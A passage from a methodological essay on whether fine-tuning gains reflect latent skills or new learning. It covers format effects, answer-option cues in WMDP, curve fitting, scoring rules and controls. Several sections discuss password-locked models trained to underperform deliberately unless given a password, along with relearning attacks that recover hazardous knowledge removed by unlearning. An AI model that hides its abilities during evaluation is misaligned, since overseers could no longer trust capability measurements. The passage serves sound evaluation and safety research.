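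Scoring only the answer tokens, or first putting all outputs into a standard form, helps separate format from skill. Suppose the model has to reply "The answer is B". Before training, its loss is 12 bits on the wording and 2 bits on the letter, and 2 bits is the loss from a blind guess among four letters. Training soon brings the loss on the wording close to zero. The loss on the whole reply has then fallen by about 86%, although the loss on the letter is still 2 bits.

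Donoway and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as a measurement of real networks. Following their advice also removes only the wording around the answer. A network can still learn shortcuts for picking the letter, such as favouring the longest option, that raise the score on the answer token.

### Multiple-choice questions about invented people

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, ran an experiment in which neither elicitation nor learning new facts could easily explain a gain. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 and 500 of the 2,000 questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have had latent knowledge of these authors, and facts about one invented author should not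 help with questions about another.

Fine-tuning nonetheless improved accuracy on the held-out questions significantly. The accuracies in Feng and colleagues' chart range from roughly 47% to 60%, so the gain was at most about 13 points. Even the lowest is far above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. TOFU's design may help explain why. One of its fictitious authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City, so someone could guess his birthplace from his name.

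Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to "spurious correlations" in the questions but do not identify them. The model may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or it may have picked up cues to the right option, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Feng and colleagues also treat the people in the training and held-out sets as distinct, which is true only if they split the data by author. If they drew 500 of the 2,000 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would have had at least one question in the training set. A repeat of the test should keep all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split. The larger sets also brought more updates, since every run lasted five epochs with batches of 16, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the added examples.

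Cues of this kind are common in multiple-choice tests. One example is WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. The paper tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, on every ordering of the four options. The model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orderings, and still did so for 39 of them when the prompt left out the question.

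A model that learned only to pick the longest option would score 42% on those biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. It could learn the rule fairly quickly. With that gap in accuracy, each example provides on average about 0.1 bits of evidence for the rule, and singling it out from 32 equally plausible cues takes 5 bits, or about 50 examples. The score would then level off, and the learning curve would look much like that of a latent skill.

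The cybersecurity questions in WMDP show a similar pattern. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of them after attempts to remove a model's knowledge and then restore it. Accuracy rose on 21 questions, and the longest option was correct on 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery was better guessing. One of the questions with the largest gains asks what the "max_len" flag does in a testing tool, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

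Models can also get better at the multiple-choice format without any cue in the options. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 pretrained models. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU. Fine-tuning every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks shrank the gap to half a point. Many of the older models started at chance and gained more than 10 points.

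The fine-tuning could in principle have taught the older models facts, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. The newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the same questions listed all four options and asked for a choice. They were therefore better at answering in the multiple-choice format, not at the content of these questions. A model that handles a format poorly can thus fail to show knowledge it has, and the early jump in a learning curve may come from learning the format.

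### Similar wording and the return of removed knowledge

Format also affects relearning, in which fine-tuning a model recovers knowledge that developers removed or suppressed. Recovery can occur even if the training examples do not contain that knowledge. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark had concluded that recovery depends on how closely the examples match the topic of the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that BLUR had used a fixed number of epochs for training sets of different sizes, so some topics received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of Harry Potter.

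They then compared topic with wording. They took a model that had learned all of TOFU and used three methods to make it forget ten of the authors. The test questions asked for those authors' full names. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same wording as the test questions, but about different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1. On average, the same-wording set scored 0.45 against the test questions and the same-author set scored 0.23.

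Retraining on similarly worded questions about other people recovered more names under all three methods. In one comparison, it restored the names after a few updates, while retraining on questions about the forgotten authors recovered none even after many. Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is …") and the name itself. The forgetting methods had suppressed the template more than the name, so retraining the template was enough to bring the name back. When they paraphrased the questions before making the model forget them, the methods suppressed both parts about equally, and after enough forgetting the names did not return.

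This experiment and the Phi-1.5 experiment use the same invented authors, but the gains have opposite meanings. Phi-1.5 had never learned the facts, so its gain reflected habits or cues. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the model produced exact full names that were not in the fine-tuning examples, so it must have kept them in its weights. Fine-tuning elicited the names by teaching the model the format. An evaluator who subtracted every gain due to format would have concluded that the model did not have the names. The two cases differ in whether a model could get the answers right by guessing.

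### Controls and what each one rules out

Several controls help an evaluator find out how much of a gain comes from format, but none is sufficient alone because each leaves some other explanation open.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the best prompt with worked examples | The model did not know what kind of answer to give | Habits that only training changes |
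| Train on the same questions with shuffled answers | The gain comes from the layout or the set of possible answers | Cues that point to the right option |
| Train on answers with good form and poor content | The gain comes from style, or from the disturbance that any training causes | Correct answers among the poor ones |
| Test in a second answer format | The gain comes from habits tied to the trained format | Real skills that the model shows in only one format |
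| Remove questions that a model can guess | The gain comes from cues in the options | Layout and other general habits |

Prompting alone can account for very large gains. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that giving five worked examples or simply rewording the question could raise accuracy more than tenfold on benchmarks of knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

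The same worked examples should also go into the prompt when testing the fine-tuned models. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained models on structural mechanics problems with different kinds of answer and tested them on problems that required a ranking. Some of the models had never produced a ranking in training, and in two cases a trained model scored below the untrained one. With two worked examples in every prompt, both cases disappeared while the untrained model's score barely changed, so the low scores had come from format failure rather than lost knowledge.

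Worked examples can fail to bring out a latent skill. Greenblatt and colleagues put one correctly answered question in every MMLU prompt and trained their password-locked model to give weak answers anyway. Fine-tuning still recovered the skill.

**Shuffled answers.** In this control, the evaluator keeps the questions and answers but pairs them at random, so the model can learn the layout and the range of possible answers but not which answer belongs to which question. If a model goes from 30% to 65% with the real answers and from 30% to 45% with shuffled ones, roughly 15 of the 35 points come from format. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels give an EDL near zero when the model's guesses already start close to uniform, but a model that has yet to learn the format could still gain from random labels.

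Comparing against runs trained on shuffled answers can underestimate format learning. At the smallest sizes, a run may make hundreds of passes over a few examples, and a model that memorises wrong answers may start giving them to other questions. The shuffled run would then score lower than it would from format learning alone, so its training length is worth tuning separately. Shuffling also breaks any link between the right answer and its length, so a gain from always picking the longest option would wrongly count as skill.

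Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on demonstrations with good form but poor content. The demonstrations came from the weak model that the locked model had learned to imitate when the password was missing. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the locked model was already giving answers of that kind, so the demonstrations should not have helped. A few weak demonstrations even produced higher scores than many.

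The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest with four times as many training epochs as the runs with good demonstrations used. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several ways to remove it and found a robust one only for MMLU, where they trained the locked model on true answers instead of another model's probabilities. On a toy task, the effect appeared in models locked by fine-tuning but not in those locked from the start of training, though they call this result preliminary. One explanation, which also fits the "Lorem ipsum" result, is that almost any further training slightly loosens a lock that fine-tuning added.

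A gain from poor demonstrations therefore does not prove that the model lacks the skill. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of its demonstrations is more informative. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though they usually stayed below their own ceiling. A model that outperforms its demonstrator is probably drawing on ability it already had.

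If fine-tuning on lettered options brings out knowledge, the model should also do better when it has to write the answer itself. Feng and colleagues tested this on unlearned models, which developers have trained to lose particular knowledge. After fine-tuning, the models recovered the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored by the most probable letter, but some recovered much less when scored by the most probable answer text.

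An optimised prompt, used instead of fine-tuning, produced a similar difference. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt raised one unlearned model's score from 30% to 54%, closing about 70% of the gap to the original model's 64%. When the model had to write its answers, the prompt raised its score from 11% to 26%, closing about 32% of the gap to the original's 60%. Some questions make sense only with their answer options, so they can't be asked in both formats. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to sort WMDP's biology questions by whether they make sense without their options.

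A gain that carries over to a second format is good evidence that the model learned or revealed more than how to format its answers, but a gain that doesn't is harder to interpret. Gan and colleagues trained models to give the same answers in four formats, including plain text and a field in JSON, a structured data format. Accuracy in the trained format rose by at least 10 points in 70 combinations of model, task and training format. In 20 of these, the average gain in the other three formats was less than a fifth as large. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training in one format raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by almost nothing in the others.

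Similarly, *SATQuest* (2025) reports that training on logic puzzles in mathematical notation brought minimal improvement on equivalent puzzles told as stories. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers a possible reason, at least for facts. It treats learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it as separate processes, and finds that the context during fine-tuning affects how the model retrieves the fact later. A model may thus have learned something that it shows only in the format it trained on. Adding worked examples of the second format to the test prompt makes the change of format less likely to hide a gain.

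Training format can also determine whether the examples help at all. On ARC, Gan and colleagues' training raised accuracy by 66 points in one format but lowered it by 1.3 points when the same answers were placed in a JSON field. As with the chess layouts, a flat learning curve in a single format is weak evidence that the model lacks a skill.

The second format has to suit the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have lost commonsense ability, by 3 points in the headline figure. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions, allowing only a letter in reply, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the untrained model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so that format could not serve as a check there.

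**Removing guessable questions.** The usual filter shows a model the options without the question and drops the items it gets right. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which builds questions about videos, instead gives a model the question and options without the video and discards the items it can solve with high confidence. Its developers also ask the question writer to keep all four options within 10–15% of one another in length and never to make the correct one the longest or shortest.

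Filtering out questions that a model can answer from the options alone can remove too much. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. Or it may infer that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to guess the missing question as well as the answer, and has another model judge whether the guess matches the original.

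A fixed filter can also miss cues that a model learns only during fine-tuning. To catch these, an evaluator could fine-tune another copy of the model on the same training set with the question text deleted. Any gain that copy makes on held-out items must come from the options and the format.

### Other checks and their cost

An evaluator with access to earlier pretraining checkpoints can also check whether weaker checkpoints achieve the same gain, as they should if it comes mainly from format. *How2Everything* (2026) used this check, applying the same training recipe to several checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and testing them on writing step-by-step instructions. Supervised fine-tuning gained between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning gained 3.6 points on a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 on the final one. The gains from reinforcement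 learning therefore depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, whereas the gains from supervised fine-tuning could have been mostly format. The paper also suggests checking whether gains spread evenly across topics, including topics missing from the training set, as gains from format should.

Most of these controls need extra testing but no extra fine-tuning. The exceptions are the shuffled answers, the poor demonstrations and the copy that never sees the questions, which would each take another 49 runs on the previous section's grid. Limiting each to three sizes, such as 16, 64 and 256, with three orderings per size, would reduce that to nine runs. Those sizes cover the part of the curve where a format jump is easiest to mistake for elicitation.

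## Fitting the curves and comparing them

After running the format controls, the evaluator has a score for each training-set size and must decide what shape of curve the scores form. Two people can look at the same chart and disagree about the shape, especially while the curve is still bending. Fitting a formula gives the evaluator numbers to compare across models, with an estimate of the error in each.

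This section uses an invented example. Two models score 20% on a 500-question test before fine-tuning, then retake it after fine-tuning on training sets of different sizes.

| Training examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 55 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Model B | 20 | 28 | 37 | 46 | 55 | 64 |

Under the rule of thumb, A's skill was latent and fine-tuning taught B.

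### Four formulas

In the formulas below, s(n) is the score after n examples, s₀ is the score before fine-tuning, and c is the ceiling that the fit estimates.

The saturating exponential is

s(n) = c − (c − s₀) × e^(−n/τ)

Each new example removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, and 37% of the gap is left after τ examples. n90 is 2.3τ. The toy learner with 200 equally common items follows this curve with τ = 200.

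The power law in error is

s(n) = c − a × n^(−b)

Here a is the distance from the ceiling after one example, and b sets how fast that distance shrinks. Doubling the data multiplies the distance by 2^(−b), so when b = 1 each doubling halves it.

The log-linear curve is

s(n) = s₁ + k × log₂(n)

where s₁ is the score after one example and k is the gain per doubling. It has no ceiling. Viering and Loog (2021), who review research on the subject in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call this form suspect for that reason, since a bounded score must eventually leave the line.

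The logistic curve in log n is

s(n) = s₀ + (c − s₀) / (1 + (m/n)^d)

The fitted curve is S-shaped when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The model closes half the gap with m examples, and d sets how steep the curve is. The number of examples needed to close 90% of the gap, n90, is m × 9^(1/d), which is 3m for a steep curve with d = 2 and 81m for a shallow one with d = 0.5.

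No single formula fits every learning curve best. The studies that Viering and Loog review often favour a power law with a ceiling below 100%, but one that fitted learning curves for decision trees on 121 datasets found that the exponential had the lowest error on 64 and the power law on 13. The shape can depend on the problem. In their example, a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. Its error falls exponentially, halving with each new example, if the two classes lie far apart, but approaches its floor as a power law if they overlap.

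A good fit is also weak evidence about the cause of a curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce indistinguishable power laws: differences between learners, a spread of learning rates within one learner, and a long tail of rare situations. As an example of the second, suppose a fine-tuned model's performance gap shrinks exponentially on each test question, but faster on some questions than on others. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the average gap shrinks as (1 + θn)^(−q), where θ and q describe the spread. This approaches a power law for large n. A model could produce this average whether it was recovering old knowledge or acquiring new knowledge.

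### Fitting models A and B

The fits below hold s₀ at the measured 20%, use the five sizes from 4 to 1,024, and minimise the squared distance between formula and score. Viering and Loog note that the common shortcut of taking logarithms first and fitting a straight line does not give the best fit to the original scores. The shortcut cannot be used for model A at all, because the gap to a ceiling of 72 is zero at the two largest sizes and zero has no logarithm.

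The table gives each formula's root-mean-square error, in points, when fitted to all five sizes. It also gives each formula's forecast of the score at 1,024 examples when fitted only to sizes up to 256.

| Formula | A: typical miss | A: forecast (true score 72) | B: typical miss | B: forecast (true score 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 | 71 | 4.5 | 52 |
| Power law, ceiling at most 100 | 0.1 | 72 | 1.3 | 61 |
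| Log-linear | 3.6 | 80 | 0.0 | 64 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.1 | 72 | 0.7 | 60 |

For A, the power law and the logistic both have a ceiling of about 72. The power law has b close to 1, and the logistic has m at about 2.2 and d at about 1.2. The exponential levels off too abruptly. To pass near 55 at 4 examples, it needs a τ of about 3.5, which puts it at 70 by 16 examples, when A has reached only 68. The power law fits well within the range of the data but badly below it. At one example, it gives A a score of about 1%, although A scored 20% before any training.

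B's numbers lie exactly on a line with s₁ = 19 and k = 4.5, which would not happen with real scores. The logistic with a ceiling of about 74 also fits B to within one point.

The forecast is a harder test than the fit, because a formula with enough parameters can fit any five points. Log-linear growth overshoots A by 8 points. The exponential undershoots B by 12, and its forecast is below the 55 that B had already scored at 256. A ceiling estimated from a curve that is still climbing is little more than a guess. The logistic fitted to B's first four sizes estimates a ceiling of 64, but B reaches 64 at the next size with no sign of levelling off.

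The evaluator can judge differences in fit against the noise in the scores, which have a standard error of about 2.2 points here. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) divides each squared miss by the squared standard error, sums the results, and adds 2 for every parameter in the formula. Lower is better, and differences under 2 mean little. For model A, the AIC is 5.7 for the exponential, 6.0 for the power law and the logistic, and 17.4 for the log-linear curve. For model B, it is 4.0 for the log-linear curve, 6.5 for the logistic, 7.7 for the power law, and 25.0 for the exponential. The data therefore rule out a log-linear curve for A and a fast exponential for B. They don't show which saturating formula suits A, and they give only weak grounds for preferring a log-linear curve to a slow logistic curve for B.

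Feng and Frank (2026) compared fits to real learning curves in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of speech around young children, using eight training-set sizes from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, and set their criteria for an adequate fit before looking at the results. The power law failed for both main datasets and both model sizes. When they left out one training-set size at a time and predicted it from the others, representative fits came within two standard deviations for at most two of the eight sizes, short of the seven they had required. In one case, the power law explained 96.5% of the variance but scored 71.9 on the AIC corrected for small samples, where lower is better, against 58.5 for the log-linear curve. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a formula is right.

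The small-sample correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(N − p − 1), where p is the number of parameters and N the number of training-set sizes. With five sizes it adds 6 to a two-parameter formula and 24 to a three-parameter one, a difference that would decide most comparisons by itself. With thirteen sizes it adds 1.2 and 2.7. A grid that doubles the size each time is therefore worth the extra training runs if the evaluator wants to choose between formulas.

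### Curves that go down

None of these formulas can describe a curve that rises, falls and rises again. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) looked for such curves in *LCDB 1.1*, a database covering 265 datasets of tabular data and 28 learning methods, most of which predate deep learning. They found significant misbehaviour in about 14% of the curves, nearly twice the share in earlier estimates. In some curves the error peaked before falling again, in some it worsened and did not recover, and in others it dropped suddenly. The share of curves with misbehaviour ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 28% for small neural networks. Some of the neural networks' peaks came from the way batch size interacts with the number of training examples, which can also occur in fine-tuning.

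The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger on curves that did not improve steadily. These results may not carry over to language models, and Yan and colleagues did not tune the methods for each size. Their test for a real drop is still useful. They compare every pair of sizes, not only neighbours, and divide the significance threshold by the number of pairs. Six sizes give 15 pairs, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.33%.

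An evaluator who finds a real drop in performance should check the training recipe before fitting anything. The most likely cause is too few updates or a bad learning rate at one training-set size, and fitting a smooth formula would spread that error across the whole curve.

### Gap closed, n90 and the missing ceiling

Model A levels off at 72, so its gap is 52 points. It closed 35 of those points (67%) with 4 examples and 92% of the gap with 16. Closing 90% takes a score of 66.8, and interpolating between the scores at 4 and 16 examples on a logarithmic axis gives an n90 of 14. The logistic and the power law both give 13, but the exponential gives 8 because it levels off too early. The choice of formula alone can therefore lower the n90 by more than a third.

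For model B, nobody can compute either number, because the ceiling is unknown. The table shows how much depends on the guess.

| Assumed ceiling for B | Gap closed at 16 examples | Gap closed at 1,024 examples | n90 if B stays on its line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39% | 100% | 520 |
| 72 | 33% | 85% | 1,600 |
| 80 | 28% | 73% | 4,800 |
| 100 | 21% | 55% | 76,000 |

The scores are not precise enough to choose among these rows. Logistic curves with ceilings fixed at 72, 80 and 100 miss B's scores by an average of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.4 points respectively, all less than the sampling error of a single score. The logistic curves also give an n90 about twice as large as the straight line does.

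The evaluator can still set a lower limit on B's n90. B reached 64, so its ceiling is at least about 64, and a higher ceiling would only raise the n90. B therefore needs at least about 500 examples, more than 35 times as many as A. The evaluator can also compare the late slopes, which do not depend on the ceiling. From 16 to 1,024 examples, or six doublings, A gained 0.7 points per doubling and B gained 4.5.

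A's n90 likewise assumes that 72 is A's ceiling. If another method brought A to 90, a score of 72 would close only 74% of the gap.

### How far to trust the numbers

The bootstrap gives an interval for n90 that reflects noise in the scores. The evaluator draws a new dataset at random from the original, with replacement, repeats the whole analysis on it, and does this at least a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting n90 values.

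The test questions are one thing to resample. Each round draws 500 questions with replacement from the 500, and it should use the same draw for every training-set size and both models, because they all answered the same questions. Suppose that between 16 and 1,024 examples, A gains 35 correct answers and loses 15, for a net gain of 20 questions, or 4 points. The standard error of that gain is 1.4 points, so the 92% gap closed at 16 examples is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. Treating the scores as coming from separate tests would make that uncertainty appear to be over 5 points.

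The training draws also need resampling. Nested training sets share examples, so each round should resample whole orderings, not individual runs. Feng and Frank did this 2,000 times, resampling complete sequences of nested datasets and then the random seeds within each. They had only three sequences and warn that this limits the precision of their intervals. Three orderings allow only ten different resamples, compared with 92,378 for ten orderings, and one round in nine on average draws the same ordering three times. If all ten orderings run up to 64 examples and only three continue further, the evaluator can resample the three complete orderings and the seven short ones as separate groups.

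In every round, the evaluator refits the formula and recomputes n90. Model A's n90 is sensitive to a single score. It would be 20 if A had scored 66 with 16 examples, and 12 if A had scored 70. An interval of roughly 10 to 25 would still be far from B's lower limit. For B, treating the five scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.35 on the slope, so the gain per doubling is 4.5 points, plus or minus 0.7. Some rounds will give no n90 because the curve has not levelled off within the grid. Dropping them would bias the interval downward, so the evaluator should report their share.

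### The axis and the scoring rule

On a linear axis, model B looks like a model with a latent skill. It gained 26 of its 44 points by 64 examples, which is the first 6% of the axis. The first 4 examples add 2 points each, while the last 768 add 9 points in total, so the curve appears to jump and then nearly level off. On a logarithmic axis, the same scores form a straight line. Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes for a related reason, which is that a linear axis can hide small but real gains at large sizes. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the score at zero examples is best drawn as a horizontal line across the chart.

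The scoring rule can also change the curve's shape. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes a dispute about language models that seem to acquire a skill suddenly as they grow. In one set of tests, GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three Stanford researchers, pointed out that the tests gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the improvement with model size became gradual.

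If an answer takes k independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. With ten steps, raising p from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Steady gains in per-step accuracy therefore look like a long flat stretch and then a leap in the score. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the effect is weaker than p^k implies.

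The same rule can make a latent skill look as if fine-tuning taught it. Suppose per-step accuracy rises from 60% to 98% and closes the gap as fast as model A did.

| Training examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 60 | 86 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| All ten steps right | 1 | 21 | 61 | 76 | 82 |

The n90 is 14 when measured per step and about 50 when measured on whole answers, although the model is the same. An evaluator comparing a ten-step task with a one-step task by whole answers would wrongly conclude that the ten-step skill was harder to bring out.

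Partial credit requires steps that a grader can mark. For multiple-choice questions, the probability the model gives the correct option can show gradual improvement instead, since it can rise from 10% to 40% before the model's first choice changes. The Brier score is an alternative that adds up, for each question, the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then averages over questions. Giving four options equal probability scores 0.75, and giving the correct option full probability scores 0.

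Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, through pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Quanta Magazine reports that Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, thinks only the right answer matters in arithmetic. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous also cares whether the whole answer is right.

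Probabilities can also mislead when a model becomes overconfident, as in Howard and Whitaker's run on science questions. It is best to plot both scores on a logarithmic axis and compute n90 from each. If n90 is 50 for accuracy and 14 for the probability score, the difference probably comes from the scoring rule.

### Models that start from different scores

Comparing A with B was easy because both started at 20%. If one model instead goes from 60% to 70% and another from 20% to 50%, the second gains three times as many points. But if both have a ceiling of 72%, the first closes 83% of the gap between its starting score and the ceiling, and the second closes 58%. The share of the gap closed is the fairer measure, but it becomes noisy when a model starts near the ceiling. An error of 2 points in the final score shifts the first model's figure by 17 percentage points and the second's by 4.

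Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) handled this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* by matching the starting scores. They compared ways of making a model forget hazardous knowledge. After applying each method, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%, measuring accuracy as the average probability of the correct option.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, MCU, concentrates the changes in directions of the model's internal activity that relearning is slow to reverse. On cybersecurity questions, the model trained with the best existing combination scored 20.2% after forgetting and 37.2% after relearning, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU added, it went from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. The starting scores differ by almost 6 points, which Xiao and colleagues say makes the gains hard to interpret.

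They therefore saved a copy of each model after every epoch of forgetting, ran relearning separately from each copy, and compared copies that began relearning at nearly the same accuracy.

| Questions | Method | After forgetting | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
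| Biology | With MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 |

MCU kept its advantage on both sets. On cybersecurity, the difference between the gains shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6, so about 40% of the apparent advantage came from the unequal starts. On biology, the difference stayed at 4.0 points.

Evaluators can use the same method wherever they have several checkpoints of a model, for instance when they hide a skill on purpose or use earlier stages of pretraining as reference models. If no checkpoints match, keeping only the questions that both models got wrong at first is a poor substitute, because it creates gains by chance. A model that guesses among four options scores 0% on the questions it has just got wrong and about 25% when it guesses on them again. Matching the models' starting scores also does not match their ceilings, which the evaluator still has to estimate for each model.

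### Trading fine-tuning data against model size

An earlier fitted formula, the "emergence law" from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), treats fine-tuning data and model strength as substitutes for each other. Snell and colleagues wanted to predict when larger future models would be able to do a task that current models fail when given only a prompt with a few examples.

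Their measure of a model's strength is its pretraining loss, L, which falls as models get better. They assume that the score stays at a floor until the loss drops below a threshold E and then rises in a straight line:

score = floor + slope × max(E − L, 0)

Fine-tuning raises the threshold, so weaker models begin to succeed. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is

E(D) = K × (log D)^α + C

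where K, α and C come from the fit. C is the threshold when log D is zero, K sets how far data moves it, and α bends the relation. To predict what a model will do with a prompt alone, Snell and colleagues set D to the number of examples in that prompt.

They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, on random subsets of the training data for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law only to 3-billion-parameter models, which scored near chance on all four tasks when prompted, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted thresholds came within 0.1 nats of the true ones (a nat is a unit of loss equal to 1.44 bits). A version with a plain power of D in place of log D generally did worse.

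The method could not forecast far ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed for prompting to elicit the skill. On the other two tasks, it required models trained on about half of the compute needed. Snell and colleagues also applied the law to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model that large exists to test the estimate.

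For one model, L is fixed, so the law implies that once D is large enough to lift the threshold above L, the score rises linearly with (log D)^α. If α is 1, the curve is log-linear. The number of examples at which it starts to rise depends on how far the model is from succeeding with a prompt. For example, if α is 1 and K is 0.05, with natural logarithms, a model whose loss is 0.1 nats worse than another's would need e² ≈ 7.4 times as many examples before its score left the floor. On this account, the data a model needs grows smoothly with its distance from the skill, and no sharp line separates a latent skill from an absent one. However, Snell and colleagues fitted the law to find the threshold, not to describe scores far above it, where the ceiling would matter.

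They also add a term for a small rise in the floor after fine-tuning. They attribute most of this rise to the model learning trivial features of the training data, such as which answers are most common, which is a form of format learning. They leave open the main question of whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced or only brings out capabilities the model already has.

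Later forecasting work has focused on pretraining. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy against computing power on small training runs and predicts accuracy in runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 points. It leaves out runs that score less than 5 points above chance, so it covers skills that have already begun to show. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a skill will appear within a single run. Across 80 runs of small models, an early warning sign typically appeared 84% of the way to emergence, and the forecasting rule held on all five runs of a configuration that Howe had not used to derive it.

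*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on a single loss figure as a measure of a model's strength. It compares ten copies of each size of Pythia, a family of open models. Copies of the same size differ only in their random starting point. The same skill appeared at different points in training in different copies, though earlier on average in larger models, and it never appeared in some of the small copies. Two models with the same architecture and pretraining data can therefore differ in whether they have a skill, so an evaluator who uses one as a reference for the other should first test the reference for that skill directly.

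## Measuring learning in bits and in trained parameters

The learning curves so far count training examples, but examples differ greatly in how much they can teach. For a model that is guessing evenly, the answer to a four-option question carries 2 bits. A worked solution of 2,000 tokens carries about 2,000 bits, at a rough rate of one bit per token. A model that needs 300 multiple-choice questions may therefore learn from less information than a model that needs one long solution. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' suggestion that MMLU took more examples than tasks with long answers because each MMLU answer carries less information.

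Donoway and colleagues count bits instead of examples, using the model's loss. If a model gives probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Training software usually reports loss in nats, which must be converted to bits. The loss depends on the model's prediction as well as on the number of possible answers. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its loss on a yes/no answer is at most 1 bit on average, but the loss is 10 bits when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. A single yes/no example can therefore pick out one of 1,024 candidate behaviours, provided that only that behaviour produces the correct answer.

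### Calculating excess description length

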